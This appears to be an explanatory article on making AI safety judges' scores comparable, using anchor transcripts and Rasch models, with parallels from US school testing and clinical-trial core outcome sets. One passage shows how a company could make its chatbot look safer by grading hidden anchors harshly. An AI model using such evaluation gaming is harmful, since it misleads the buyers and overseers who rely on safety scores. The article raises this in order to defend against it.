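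The conversion fails if B's rubric leaves out a type of harm. Suppose 60% of the harm in each anchor transcript comes from bad emergency advice and 40% from dangerous drug combinations, and B's rubric covers only the first. B's score for each anchor transcript is still 0.6 times the true harm, so the companies arrive at the same formula as before. But B's chatbot gives fairly good emergency advice and terrible advice about drugs. Its true harm is 0.50, but only 0.10 of that comes from emergency advice, so B's rubric gives it 0.10. The formula converts that to 0.27, so B's chatbot looks much safer than A's, which scored 0.40. A's rubric would still have given B's chatbot 0.60.

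Adding more anchor transcripts with the same mix of harms would only make the companies more confident in a formula that doesn't work for B's chatbot. Varying the mix would reveal the problem. Suppose two transcripts each have a true harm of 0.50, but one contains only bad emergency advice and the other only dangerous drug combinations. A's rubric gives both 0.60, while B's gives the first 0.50 and the second 0. As an extreme case of such a mismatch, the National Research Council points out that a link between a reading test and a mathematics test is easy to calculate, but the converted scores would not clearly measure either skill.

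Organizations could use shared models as anchors instead of shared transcripts. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) does this for different subsets of benchmark questions by having the same models answer all of them and aligning the results. If A and B each ran their full evaluation on the same public models, the conversion between their scores would also account for differences in their test prompts. But ten shared models would provide only ten pairs of scores, far fewer than a set of transcripts would.

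### Estimating how strict each judge is

With more than two organizations, it is simpler to put every judge on one scale than to convert scores pair by pair. The many-facet Rasch model, which testers developed for exams with human raters, does this. For transcripts that judges score for safety, with higher scores meaning safer, the model is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta_n - d_i - s_j - t_k$$

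The left side is the log of the odds that a judge gives a score of $k$ rather than $k-1$. On the right, $\theta_n$ is how safe transcript $n$ is, $d_i$ is how hard it is to score well on criterion $i$, $s_j$ is the severity of judge $j$, and $t_k$ is how hard it is to get from score $k-1$ to score $k$. If the other terms add up to 1, a judge with a severity of 0 will choose the higher of the two scores 73% of the time, a judge with a severity of 1 will choose it 50% of the time, and a judge with a severity of 2 will choose it 27% of the time.

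To fit the model, researchers collect scores from several judges on overlapping sets of transcripts and use software to find the values that best explain the scores. A judge that scores the same transcripts lower than the others do is estimated to be more severe, while a transcript that all the judges score low gets a low estimate itself. This works only if the judges' sets overlap, directly or through other judges. Choi and colleagues fix their scale by assuming that the quality of the responses has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If A and B did that separately, each company's average transcript would be at about 0, even if B's were far more dangerous.

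The basic model has no loadings, so it corrects only for strictness. In the example of A and B, a similar correction would add the difference between the anchor means, 0.24, to all of B's scores. B's chatbot would then get 0.54, which puts the two chatbots in the right order but understates the gap between them. The model also assumes that a judge is equally strict about everything. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits separate models to human and AI ratings of summaries and, because of this assumption, also reports how far the predicted ratings are from the actual ones.

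Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested that assumption on hate speech. They first fitted a Rasch model to existing ratings by 11,143 people, who had answered ten questions about each comment they read. They then kept the comment and question values from that model fixed and estimated the strictness of nine language models. All nine labeled comments as hateful more readily than the median human.

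But the size of the gap depended on the question. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 differed significantly from what the model's overall strictness predicted. All the models were especially likely to label a comment hate speech, but they were generally less likely than predicted to label it as dehumanizing or as a call for violence or genocide. The gap also depended on whom a comment was about, and it differed significantly from the prediction in 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than predicted, while most flagged comments about gay people less readily. A single correction for each model would therefore be wrong for a deployer whose users face mostly one kind of abuse.

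### How well calibration works for AI judges

The best evidence on what anchors can fix comes from essay grading. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national high school exam on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest averaged 189 points below. The models' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, which did not reveal this difference. On a set of English essays, the gap between the strictest and most lenient models was 15 to 33% of the scale, while two trained humans differed by about 1%.

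Sunkavalli then corrected each judge with 100 anchor essays that had human scores, and checked the result on other essays:

| Correction | Typical error (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Add a constant | 160 |
| Linear equating | 154 |
| Match percentiles | 178 |

With ten anchors, a constant correction reduced the error to 167, and going from 30 to 100 anchors improved it by only 2 points. Matching percentiles did worse than the simpler methods because it fitted quirks of the anchor set. Most of the error remained after every correction, since a formula can correct for a judge's general strictness but not for its disagreements with people about particular essays. Some of those disagreements may come from mistakes in the human scores.

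This makes decisions about single transcripts unreliable. With a pass mark of 600, one strict judge wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, judged against human scores. After the correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. Averages are much more reliable. When one judge model replaced its predecessor, scores for the same essays fell by 133 points. Fresh anchors for the new version reduced the gap to almost nothing, give or take about 13 points. A buyer who compares two chatbots' average scores also benefits from this greater reliability, provided that the judges' errors don't all concern the same type of harm.

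An organization also can't assume that a correction for its judge's strictness under one rubric will work under another. When Sunkavalli asked for a single overall grade instead of five separate ones, the judges' strictness changed by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, with some becoming stricter and others more lenient.

Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, fits a separate straight line for every pair of judge and rubric, usually with 50 to 100 anchors. The fit for a new rubric with only five anchors can use information from the organization's other rubrics, on the assumption that the judge behaves similarly with all of them. If the slope is probably below about 0.3, the judge's scores hardly follow the human ones, and Morandi advises fixing the prompt instead of correcting the scores.

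A straight-line conversion stops improving once there are enough anchors to estimate the line. In Morandi's test, a more flexible method did no better than a straight line with 100 anchors, but with 1,500 it cut the average error from 0.36 to 0.32 on a five-point scale. The test conditions were favorable, because Morandi created the judge's bias artificially and used GPT-4's scores in place of human ones.

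*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that rescaling a judge's scores separately for each rubric reduced their agreement with human ratings when there were fewer than about 40 to 80 anchors, and for one model it never helped. Putting examples with human ratings into the judge's prompt worked better, but the correlation with human ratings was still only 0.184. This may not contradict Sunkavalli's success with ten anchors. Adding a constant requires one estimate, while fitting a line requires two and is difficult when the judge's scores correlate so weakly with human ratings.

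### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers use a similar method that doesn't need equal distances between scores. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) addresses the problem that people understand the same question differently. Respondents rate themselves and also some short descriptions of hypothetical people, called anchoring vignettes. Since everyone reads the same vignettes, differences in the vignette ratings show differences in how respondents use the scale.

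The simplest correction replaces each person's answer with its position among their own ratings of the vignettes. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* uses three vignettes, which turn a five-point answer into a seven-point one. An answer below the lowest vignette becomes 1, one equal to it becomes 2, one between the lowest and the middle vignette becomes 3, and so on up to 7.

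The same recoding would work for two judges that rate harm from 1 to 5. Suppose company A's judge gives three anchor transcripts a 2, a 3 and a 5, while company B's judge gives them a 1, a 2 and a 4. Each judge then gives a 3 to a transcript from its own company's chatbot. A's 3 equals its judge's score for the middle anchor, so it becomes a 4. B's 3 falls between its judge's scores for the middle and worst anchors, so it becomes a 5. B's transcript is therefore more harmful, although both companies reported a 3.

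The method fails when a judge gives several anchors the same score or puts them in the wrong order, but the companies can learn from this that their rubrics measure different things. For example, if the worst anchor is the chatbot that recommended ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin, and B's rubric ignores drug combinations, B's judge may rate it as the least harmful of the three.

*Testing the construct validity of a health transition question* describes the two assumptions behind vignettes. Response consistency means that people judge themselves by the standards they apply to the vignettes. Vignette equivalence means that everyone sees the vignettes as describing the same construct on the same scale. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions with older people in eight African and Asian countries and found that neither held between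 countries. Hu, Lee and colleagues also say that studies often violate the assumptions, and they tried replacing the text with pictures in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (2022).

Response consistency should be easier to achieve with AI judges, because a judge scores the anchors and the chatbot's transcripts in the same way and doesn't have to rate itself. It might still favor transcripts from its own model family, though. Vignette equivalence is the bigger problem, because two companies that define dangerous advice differently will see different amounts of harm in the same anchor.

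### What happened in American schools

American states have long wanted tests that fit their own curricula, while parents and politicians want to compare results across the country. In 1997 President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests. Some opponents suggested statistically linking existing tests instead, and Congress asked the National Research Council whether this would work. The council concluded that it was not feasible to put the full range of state and commercial tests on one scale, or to report individual students' results from them on the scale of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test. Linking fewer tests wouldn't help much either, unless they were very similar.

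In the early 1970s, the Anchor Test Study linked eight commercial reading tests that made up almost 90% of the reading tests in use in the states. It gave pairs of tests to 21 groups of about 5,000 students each, and the resulting links were reasonably accurate. But according to the National Research Council, the links were obsolete by the time the study came out, mainly because the tests had changed.

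Later studies found that a link could work for a state's average but not for groups or individual students within the state. North Carolina's test predicted statewide NAEP results with modest error, but the formula needed separate adjustments of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. In a study of four states, the 95% confidence interval for a single student's converted score was almost 2 standard deviations wide. The National Academies' *Coming to Terms* distinguishes accuracy, which improves with more test-takers, from consistency across groups, which depends on the tests and on what the students have learned. Testing more students won't remove the bias if a test suits one state's curriculum better than another's.

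Links between tests also became less accurate once the results mattered. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores on the states' own tests rose somewhat more than scores on NAEP, probably because teachers had adapted their lessons to the state test. A link made before teachers adapted would overstate students' NAEP scores. California considered letting school districts choose from a list of linked tests, with financial rewards for schools that did well. Many people feared that districts would pick the test closest to what they already taught, and the state dropped the plan and chose a single statewide test. A developer that trains its model on its own rubric, or chooses the rubric that suits its model, would distort a link between safety scores in the same way.

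Congress also asked whether states could put some national questions into their own tests. The National Research Council's *Embedding Questions* (1999) concluded that, under most circumstances, states should not use this method to give students national scores. A small selection of questions gives unreliable scores and may not represent the whole test. Students may also answer the same question differently depending on the questions around it, the time of year and how much the result matters. According to the report, a more promising approach is to give the entire national test under standard conditions and let states add their own questions separately.

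Some of these problems don't apply to AI judges. A judge doesn't get tired, and it can grade each transcript separately, so the surrounding questions needn't affect its grades. Testing both rubrics on the same material also costs far less than putting thousands of children through two exams. But differences in content, unrepresentative samples and high stakes would cause as much trouble for safety scores as they did for schools.

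The National Research Council did think that common questions might show whether a state's standards are about as hard to meet as a set of national standards. Federal researchers compare states' standards differently, by mapping each state's pass mark onto the NAEP scale. If 70% of a state's students pass its test, they find the NAEP score that 70% of its students reach. That score, which might be 241, is the state's standard on the NAEP scale. *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (Yee and Cramer, 2026) gives the latest full results, from tests in 2022. The table shows the gap in NAEP points between the strictest and most lenient states. For comparison, the last column gives the distance between two of NAEP's own levels, Basic and Proficient.

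| Grade and subject | 2013 | 2019 | 2022 | Basic to Proficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 reading | 76 | 38 | 49 | 30 |
| Grade 4 mathematics | 49 | 38 | 33 | 35 |
| Grade 8 reading | 65 | 52 | 49 | 38 |
| Grade 8 mathematics | 53 | 45 | 52 | 37 |

So a student could count as proficient in one state while falling far short in another. The gap has narrowed since 2013 in three of the four rows, but it remains large decades after the first attempts to link the tests. Yee and Cramer warn that a stricter standard isn't necessarily better, and that states with the same test and standard can get different estimates.

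Mapping can still reveal when a state has moved its pass mark. Oklahoma reported that the share of its fourth-graders who were proficient in reading rose 24 percentage points between 2022 and 2024. FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States* explains that the state had lowered its standards and didn't say so when it released the results. In 2022, Oklahoma was one of six states whose standard for fourth-grade reading mapped to NAEP's Proficient level. In the National Center for Education Statistics' *2024 preliminary findings*, Oklahoma's standard maps only to Basic.

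Safety evaluators could check whether a company's standard has changed by having it regrade the same anchor transcripts over time. If the company suddenly gives passing grades to many more of them, its standard has become more lenient, regardless of any changes to its chatbot. This check is much easier than converting every score.

### What anchor transcripts must be like

Anchor transcripts need to vary in both the type and the severity of harm, and the two shouldn't always go together. Otherwise the companies can't notice that a rubric leaves something out, as in the drug combination example. Extreme cases alone are of little use, because every rubric will give them the same score. *Correcting bias in self-rated quality of life* omitted the most severe vignette of an earlier study for a similar reason. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found that when evaluations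 compare every model with one reference model, a bad choice of reference could lower the correlation with human rankings by up to 0.30. Most anchors should therefore be cases that rubrics might plausibly disagree about, including some close to the pass mark.

The anchors should also resemble the transcripts whose scores the organizations want to convert. They can't learn how strict a judge is with a therapy chatbot from a set of pharmacy conversations. If each type of harm needs its own line and each line needs 40 to 80 anchors, ten types would require 400 to 800 transcripts.

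Judges should score the anchors without seeing earlier scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that showing a judge an earlier, low score for an unchanged answer compromises its independence. The organization also shouldn't know which transcripts are anchors. B could make its chatbot look safer by grading the anchors harshly and its own transcripts normally. If it raised its anchor mean from 0.21 to 0.31, its chatbot's score of 0.30 would convert to 0.43 instead of 0.60, almost level with A's 0.40. Mixing the anchors with ordinary transcripts makes this much harder.

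Organizations need to regrade the anchors whenever the judge or the rubric changes. In Sunkavalli's study, regrading the same 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of five changes of judge model, but detecting the smallest change took about 100 essays. The anchors also go out of date as chatbots change and new harms appear. If the organizations replace a quarter of the set at a time, the other three quarters can link the new set to the old one.

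Finally, the anchors must stay out of training data. A judge that has learned the right scores for the anchors will look well calibrated on them but may still be too harsh or lenient on everything else. Sunkavalli tested for memorization by giving each judge the first 150 words of an essay and comparing its continuation with the original. None of the judges appeared to have memorized the essays, but Sunkavalli calls this a weak test, so keeping the anchors secret until they are retired is safer.

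## How did clinical trials agree on what to measure?

Linking tries to make results comparable when the rubrics already differ. Medical researchers had a similar problem with clinical trials, and since the 1990s many of them have tried to prevent it by agreeing on what to measure before trials begin.

### Trials that reviewers couldn't combine

An outcome is anything a trial measures to find out what a treatment does, such as survival, pain or the number of swollen joints. To learn whether a drug works, reviewers gather all the trials of it and pool the results in a meta-analysis, which gives a more precise estimate than a single trial. They can only pool results from trials that measured the same outcomes.

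Clinical trials often didn't agree on what to measure. *The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017), a guide to standardizing outcomes, cites a survey of 10,000 trials involving people with schizophrenia, which had used 2,194 different measurement scales. In a review of cancer trials, more than 25,000 outcomes appeared only once or twice. The problem persists in newer fields. *Establishing Core Outcome Sets to Advance Evidence Synthesis in Behavior Analysis* (2026) describes a review of 30 studies on supporting children with challenging behavior. The reviewers couldn't do a meta-analysis because some studies reported how often the behavior occurred, while others reported how long it took to start or the percentage by which it fell.

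Freedom to choose outcomes also lets researchers hide bad results. If a drug improves sleep but not pain, the published paper may mention only sleep. *Managing the incidence of selective reporting bias* cites an analysis in which 40 to 62% of trials had changed, omitted or introduced at least one primary outcome, the outcome a trial treats as most important. It also reports that statistically significant results have two to four times the odds of being published. According to *Assessing the potential for outcome reporting bias in a review*, nearly a fifth of the significant meta-analyses in a large set of reviews would have lost significance after correcting for this bias. A company does much the same thing when it drops a safety criterion because its chatbot keeps failing it.

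### A minimum for every trial

A core outcome set is an agreed minimum list of outcomes that all trials of one health condition should measure and report. Researchers can add other outcomes, and the COMET Initiative's *About COMET* page says it expects them to keep exploring these. A trial's primary outcome doesn't have to come from the set. If pain is in the set, reviewers can expect every trial to report it and will notice if a paper leaves it out.

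The World Health Organization (WHO) published an early list of minimum requirements for cancer trials after several efforts in the 1970s, but the best-known work began in rheumatology. Tugwell, Boers and colleagues (2007) recall in *OMERACT* that two of them compared European and North American trials of rheumatoid arthritis and noticed that they used different outcomes. The two organized a conference in Maastricht in 1992 to agree on a minimum set. Participants filled in a questionnaire beforehand, heard evidence on how well each measure worked, discussed it in small groups and voted electronically. The conference became OMERACT, now short for Outcome Measures in Rheumatology, a network that has since written core outcome sets for many other rheumatic conditions.

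The COMET Initiative (Core Outcome Measures in Effectiveness Trials) spread the idea to the rest of medicine. It began in January 2010 with a meeting in Liverpool of more than 110 people, including patients, journal editors, funders and regulators. COMET promotes core sets, publishes guidance on developing them and keeps a public database of finished and ongoing projects, partly to prevent duplicate work. In 2014 a researcher in Watford, England, contacted COMET about a core set for delirium, and in 2015 another in Toronto did the same. Neither knew about the other, so COMET put them in touch and they began working together. By the end of 2019, the database covered 370 core sets.

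### From a long list to a short one

The developers of a core set first decide which condition, patients and treatments it applies to. A set for prostate cancer might cover every patient or only those whose cancer hasn't spread, and every treatment or only surgery. Williamson and colleagues say this decision can be one of the hardest parts. They also recommend that developers publish a protocol before they start, including the rule for deciding when people agree. Otherwise the developers could look at the votes and then pick a threshold that lets in their favorite outcomes.

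Developers next compile a long list of candidate outcomes, usually from published trials. Those trials only show what earlier researchers thought was worth measuring, so the handbook also recommends interviewing patients if their views are missing from the literature. *Developing a core outcome set for clinical trials of traditional Chinese medicine* (2025), which covers rheumatoid arthritis, reports finding 52 distinct outcomes in 69 studies and interviewing 72 patients.

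Patients don't usually talk about "outcomes", so the wording of the questions matters. Researchers working on acne asked people how they decide whether a treatment has been effective, and mentioned that doctors do things like count spots.

Merging duplicates takes some judgment. A review of bowel cancer surgery found 17 definitions of a leak at the point where the surgeon rejoins the bowel. In weight-loss surgery, developers reduced 41 ways of assessing weight to one item. At this stage they wanted to know only whether weight matters, so they could ignore the differences between the 41.

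Most developers then run a Delphi study, a survey that usually has two or three rounds. Participants rate each outcome anonymously, see a summary of the group's ratings and rate it again. Researchers at RAND developed the method in the 1950s. It lets people in many countries take part and keeps prominent participants from dominating the discussion. A common scale runs from 1 to 9, where 1 to 3 means that an outcome has limited importance and 7 to 9 means that it is critical.

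A common rule is to include an outcome if at least 70% of participants rate it 7 to 9 and fewer than 15% rate it 1 to 3. The second condition excludes outcomes that a sizable minority considers unimportant. Suppose 100 people rate two outcomes, and 72 of them rate each one 7 to 9. If 10 people rate the first outcome 1 to 3 and 18 rate the second that low, only the first is included.

These thresholds are conventions. Some developers have required 75% support, and others have required 60% in at least three of four groups. If the rule is lenient, the list becomes too long to be a minimum, but a strict rule may leave out something important. For esophageal cancer surgery, developers started with 67 outcomes and a lenient rule. They kept an outcome if at least half of either patients or professionals rated it 7 to 9 and no more than 15% of that same group rated it low. In the second round, they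 raised the 50% threshold to 70%.

Delphi studies can also exaggerate agreement. Participants who learn they are in the minority may be more likely to drop out, which makes the remaining group look more united than the original one. Developers can check for this by comparing the early ratings of those who left with the ratings of those who stayed.

The handbook recommends a final meeting at which representatives of the main groups discuss the results, vote again if necessary and agree on the set. The developers then publish the set and explain how they reached it. They should also review it periodically, since new treatments and evidence may change what is worth measuring. Tugwell and colleagues describe OMERACT's guidelines as forever "preliminary" for this reason.

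It isn't clear how much a core set depends on the method used to develop it. Two projects on childhood asthma, one using an expert panel and the other a Delphi study of clinicians plus interviews with parents and children, produced overlapping but different sets. Two projects on lupus used different methods and got very similar results. Williamson and colleagues say there is no gold standard for developing a core set, and a few comparisons like these aren't enough to establish one.

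### Why patients' votes count separately

When patients' and clinicians' votes are pooled, the result can depend on how many of each the organizers invite. Suppose 90% of patients and 40% of clinicians consider fatigue critical, and hardly anyone considers it unimportant. With 20 patients and 80 clinicians, fatigue gets 18 + 32 = 50 votes out of 100 and fails the 70% rule. With 80 patients and 20 clinicians, it gets 72 + 8 = 80 votes and passes.

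Actual panels can be even more unbalanced. One project on gout pooled the votes of 26 rheumatologists and three industry representatives. Inviting equal numbers of patients and professionals doesn't solve the problem. Three studies found that patients gave higher average ratings than professionals in the first round, so patients would have more influence on which outcomes pass.

If the organizers count each group separately, they need a rule for combining the results. Requiring every group to agree could exclude the outcome that matters most to patients. Accepting any outcome that one group wants could make the set too long, and the result would be hard to call a consensus. One project on pain compromised by accepting an outcome if both patients and clinicians met the 70% and 15% conditions, or if at least 90% of either group rated it 7 to 9. Under that rule, fatigue would be included with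 either list of invitees.

The groups can still influence each other. In randomized experiments within Delphi studies, some participants saw each group's ratings separately, while others saw only their own group's. Those who saw both agreed more in the end about which outcomes to keep. The handbook recommends this kind of feedback for all Delphi studies.

Fatigue is also the best-known example of an outcome that patients added. OMERACT developed its first core set for rheumatoid arthritis without patient input. Respondents to a later email survey identified fatigue and sleep as missing, and patients at OMERACT's sixth conference in 2002 confirmed how much fatigue mattered. According to *Psychometric properties of the single-item measure, severity of worst tiredness*, patients with rheumatoid arthritis find only pain more bothersome. OMERACT endorsed fatigue as an additional core outcome in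 2006.

Doctors and patients still differ on which aspects of the disease matter most. In *Refractory inflammatory arthritis definition and model* (2023), a Delphi study on arthritis that doesn't respond to treatment, rheumatologists ranked joint activity highest, while patients ranked fatigue and disease activity equal first. But patients don't always mention everything that matters to them. In some focus groups, they were reluctant to talk about sexual health, and professionals identified it instead.

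Of the 227 core sets published by the end of 2014, only 19% reported including patients as participants. By April 2016, 88% of ongoing projects did. OMERACT (2026) now has a toolkit that prepares patients to help shape its core sets as research partners. However, Karumbi, Gorst and colleagues (2021) found in *Inclusion of participants from low-income and middle-income countries in core outcome sets* that only 75 of the 370 sets involved anyone from a low- or middle-income country, and only four projects began in one. A set that developers call international may therefore reflect the priorities of a few rich countries.

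### First what, then how

By the end of this process the developers have a list of words such as "fatigue" and "pain", but they haven't yet agreed on how to measure them. Williamson and colleagues cite a scheme that divides a fully specified outcome into four parts. The table shows the scheme's example, anxiety, and the same four parts for the pharmacy chain's chatbot.

| Part | Trial of a treatment for anxiety | Safety test of the chatbot |
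|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Anxiety | Recommending dangerous drug combinations |
| Instrument | Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale | A rubric criterion and the judge that applies it |
| Result for each case | Change in a patient's score since the start | Whether any reply in a transcript fails the criterion |
| Summary of all cases | Share of patients whose score fell by more than 50% | Share of transcripts that fail |

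A core outcome set in the narrow sense covers only the first row, what to measure. Of the 227 sets, 63% covered only that, 35% covered both what and how to measure in a single process, and 2% covered them in two separate stages. Clarke and Williamson (2016), in *Core outcome sets and systematic reviews*, add that researchers may also need to agree on when to measure. Two trials can use the same pain scale and still be hard to compare if one measures pain after six weeks and the other after a year.

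Developers have good reasons to settle the first row separately. If they began with the available questionnaires, they would tend to overlook outcomes that nobody knows how to measure well. Starting with what matters reveals these gaps, which researchers can then try to fill. Separating the two questions also lets patients explain why fatigue matters without knowing how to validate a questionnaire, and lets statisticians help choose the questionnaire without having a say in what matters. Anyone who has developed a questionnaire has a conflict of interest, because they may want the set to include whatever it measures.

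The same order would make sense for safety rubrics. Two pharmacy chains could quickly agree to test for dangerous drug combinations, even if they needed months to decide which combinations count as dangerous. Their scores wouldn't be comparable until they had decided.

### Choosing an instrument

COMET worked with COSMIN, a group that develops standards for health measurement instruments, on a guideline for the second stage. *How to select outcome measurement instruments* (Prinsen, Vohra et al., 2016) presents the guideline, which is based on a three-round Delphi study with 95 experts from 14 countries. Under the guideline, developers should define the outcome and the patients precisely, search for all existing instruments, assess their quality and then choose one. Ninety percent of the experts agreed that each core outcome should have only one instrument, to make trials easier to compare.

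Developers first assess an instrument's content validity, or how well its content reflects the outcome it is supposed to measure. If this is poor or unknown, they discard the instrument without checking anything else, because a questionnaire that measures the wrong thing isn't useful even if it is reliable. Otherwise, they check whether its questions fit together statistically, and then its other properties, such as whether it can detect change. The instrument also has to be practical, which depends on things like its cost, its length and whether patients understand it.

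One of the nine properties in the guideline is cross-cultural validity. Researchers test it with multiple-group factor analysis or by looking for differential item functioning, so it is a form of measurement invariance. It received the least support of the nine, with 70% of the experts considering it relevant to choosing an instrument, compared with 93% for content validity. That is surprisingly low for a guideline meant to make trials comparable, because many trials recruit patients in several countries.

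Prinsen and colleagues also made exceptions to their consensus rule, which required fewer than 15% of the experts to disagree. Between 15 and 19% opposed each of three final recommendations, but the steering committee kept them because nobody had given an argument against them. No patients took part in this study either, a limitation the team acknowledges.

OMERACT has its own test for instruments, the OMERACT filter. Its three criteria are truth (does the instrument measure what it should, without bias?), discrimination (can it distinguish between the situations of interest, such as before and after treatment?) and feasibility (do researchers have the time and money to use it?). Researchers found 23 scales for measuring fatigue in rheumatoid arthritis, but only six had enough evidence to pass most of the criteria. OMERACT endorsed fatigue as a core outcome only after further work showed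 that researchers could measure changes in it. So the two stages weren't completely separate, and the lack of a proven instrument may have delayed the endorsement of an outcome that patients had already identified as important.

Even when trials agree on which outcome to measure, their results may not be comparable if they use different instruments. One trial might ask patients how severe their worst tiredness was, while another asks how much tiredness interfered with their work. If a drug made the worst hour of the day more bearable without helping anyone work, only the first trial would find a benefit.

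Reviewers often deal with different scales by dividing each trial's effect by the standard deviation of its scores. This puts the results in the same units, but the standard deviation is smaller when a trial recruits very similar patients. An improvement of 10 points is 0.5 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 20, and 1.0 if it is 10. The same drug will therefore look more effective in a trial with very similar patients, even if it helps each patient by the same amount.

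### The rheumatoid arthritis set

Kirkham, Boers and colleagues (2013), in *Outcome measures in rheumatoid arthritis randomised trials over the last 50 years*, describe what trials of the disease were like before the core set. Researchers rarely asked patients for their own assessments. Some measures hardly responded to change, and others duplicated each other. In 1994, WHO and the International League of Associations for Rheumatology ratified a set of seven outcomes for drug trials, plus an eighth for trials that last at least a year:

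| Core outcome | What it measures | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Tender joints | How many joints hurt when pressed | Clinician's examination |
| Swollen joints | How many joints are swollen | Clinician's examination |
| Pain | How much pain the patient feels | Patient |
| Patient global assessment | How the patient is doing overall | Patient |
| Physician global assessment | How the patient is doing overall | Physician |
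| Physical disability | Difficulty with everyday tasks such as dressing | Patient questionnaire |
| Acute phase reactants | Inflammation in the body | Blood test |
| Radiographs (trials of a year or more) | Damage to the joints | X-ray |

The set includes separate overall assessments by the patient and the physician because the two may disagree, and reviewers can see when they do. The eighth outcome applies only to longer trials because joint damage develops slowly.

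Suppose a Dutch team tests a drug for six months and a Canadian team tests it for two years. Both should report the first seven outcomes, and the Canadian team should also take X-rays. Either team can add other outcomes that interest it, such as sleep or time off work. A reviewer can then compare the two trials on the seven shared outcomes and either ignore the additions or discuss them separately. The difference in trial length still matters when comparing the results.

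But the set specifies outcomes and not the instruments for measuring them, so the two teams could measure disability with different questionnaires. When Kirkham and colleagues checked whether trials had measured the core outcomes, they accepted a broad range of instruments for each one and called the variety a separate problem. They also counted a core outcome as measured if a trial reported it only as part of a composite score. A reviewer who wanted only the pain results from such a trial would have to ask the researchers for them.

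OMERACT's *Rheumatoid Arthritis Working Group* page says the group still maintains the set. The page lists patients among those who originally agreed on it, although the handbook says they weren't involved at first. Even the minimum can differ between organizations. OMERACT had recommended adding fatigue, but as of 2013 neither the American nor the European rheumatology association had ratified an updated set.

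## Did core outcome sets make trials comparable?

Core outcome sets can make trials comparable only if researchers use them and reviewers can then combine the results. There is a fair amount of evidence on the first condition and very little on the second.

### How many trials measure the full set

Hughes, Clarke and Williamson (2021), in *A systematic review finds Core Outcome Set uptake varies widely*, searched the papers that cite 337 reports of core sets for studies of uptake, meaning how many trials or reviews use a set. They found 26 studies, which covered only 17 sets. The share of trials that measured a full set ranged from 0% for gout to 82% for rheumatoid arthritis. The studies measured full use for 11 sets, and for eight of these at least one study found a rate of 20% or less. More than half of the studies were about rheumatology and none were about cancer, the field with the most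 core sets, so the review can't give an average for medicine as a whole.

Shorey, Williamson and Dodd (2025), in *Assessing 5-year follow-up of core outcome set uptake*, checked the uptake of two sets from 2018, one for hidradenitis suppurativa (a painful skin disease) and one for bronchiectasis (a lung disease). They used trial registries, which are public databases where researchers list the outcomes they plan to measure. The table combines their results with some from Hughes and colleagues.

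| Condition | Outcomes in the set | Trials checked | Trials with the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 7, or 8 in long trials | 143 | 81% |
| Hidradenitis suppurativa | 6 | 19 | 63% |
| Psoriatic arthritis | 6 | 22 | 59% |
| Hip or knee osteoarthritis | 3, or 4 in long trials | 382 | 45% |
| Hip fracture | 5 | 311 | 12% |
| Prevention of falls | 5 | 34 | 3% |
| Bronchiectasis | 18 | 24 | 0% |

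Eighteen outcomes are probably too many for most trials, but a short list doesn't guarantee that trials will measure everything on it. The developers of the bronchiectasis set had recommended prioritizing five of the 18, but only one of the 24 trials planned to measure all five. Hughes and colleagues found no relationship between the length of a set and its uptake.

Few trials may measure a full core outcome set even when most measure some of its outcomes. Of 156 trials of opioids for chronic pain, 99% measured pain, but only 7% measured how well patients got on with other people. A reviewer could compare nearly all of these trials on pain, but only about 11 on relationships.

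Matvienko-Sikar, Avery and colleagues (2022), in *Use of core outcome sets was low in clinical trials*, examined 95 trials from five leading medical journals and found that 93 didn't report using a core outcome set. *Effects of Interprofessional Collaborative Practice in Older Adults' Hip Fractures Care* (2026) cites this as 98% "non-adoption". That is a bit unfair to the researchers who ran the trials, because for 62 of the 93, Matvienko-Sikar and colleagues could find no relevant set that existed when the trial began. They compared the other 31 trials with the existing sets, and in 23% of these comparisons the trial had covered every core outcome, at least partly, without mentioning the set.

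Because of that overlap, it helps to know what trials measured before a set existed. *Outcome measures in prehabilitation interventions for total hip and knee arthroplasty* (2025) reviews trials of programs that prepare patients for joint replacement. Trials from before the 2017 core set covered an average of 41% of its outcomes, and later trials covered 37%. In *A Systematic Mapping Review of Core Outcome Reporting in Surgical Research* (2026), none of 58 studies of esophageal cancer surgery reported the full core set for that surgery, either before or after the set was published.

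### Did regulators cause the rise in arthritis?

The rheumatoid arthritis set dates from 1994. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) endorsed it in 1996, and the European Medicines Agency did so in 1998. Kirkham and colleagues checked 350 trials from before and after the set's publication. Adding up their results for different treatments gives these totals:

| Type of trial | Full set, up to 1994 | Full set, after 1994 |
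|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 15 of 99 (15%) | 68 of 105 (65%) |
| Other treatments, such as diet or rehabilitation | 3 of 81 (4%) | 13 of 65 (20%) |

According to COMET Initiative's *COS Uptake* page, 60 to 70% of trials measured the full set in 2009. Kirkham's next study, *A methodological approach for assessing the uptake of core outcome sets* (2017), put the figure at 81%, and in a third study it stayed just above 80% until 2018. The increase didn't come from researchers measuring more of everything, because the average number of clinical outcomes per trial has barely changed since 1990. But some of the apparent rise from about 70% to 81% may come from the change of sample, since the first study included treatments such as exercise, while the second covered only drug trials in a registry.

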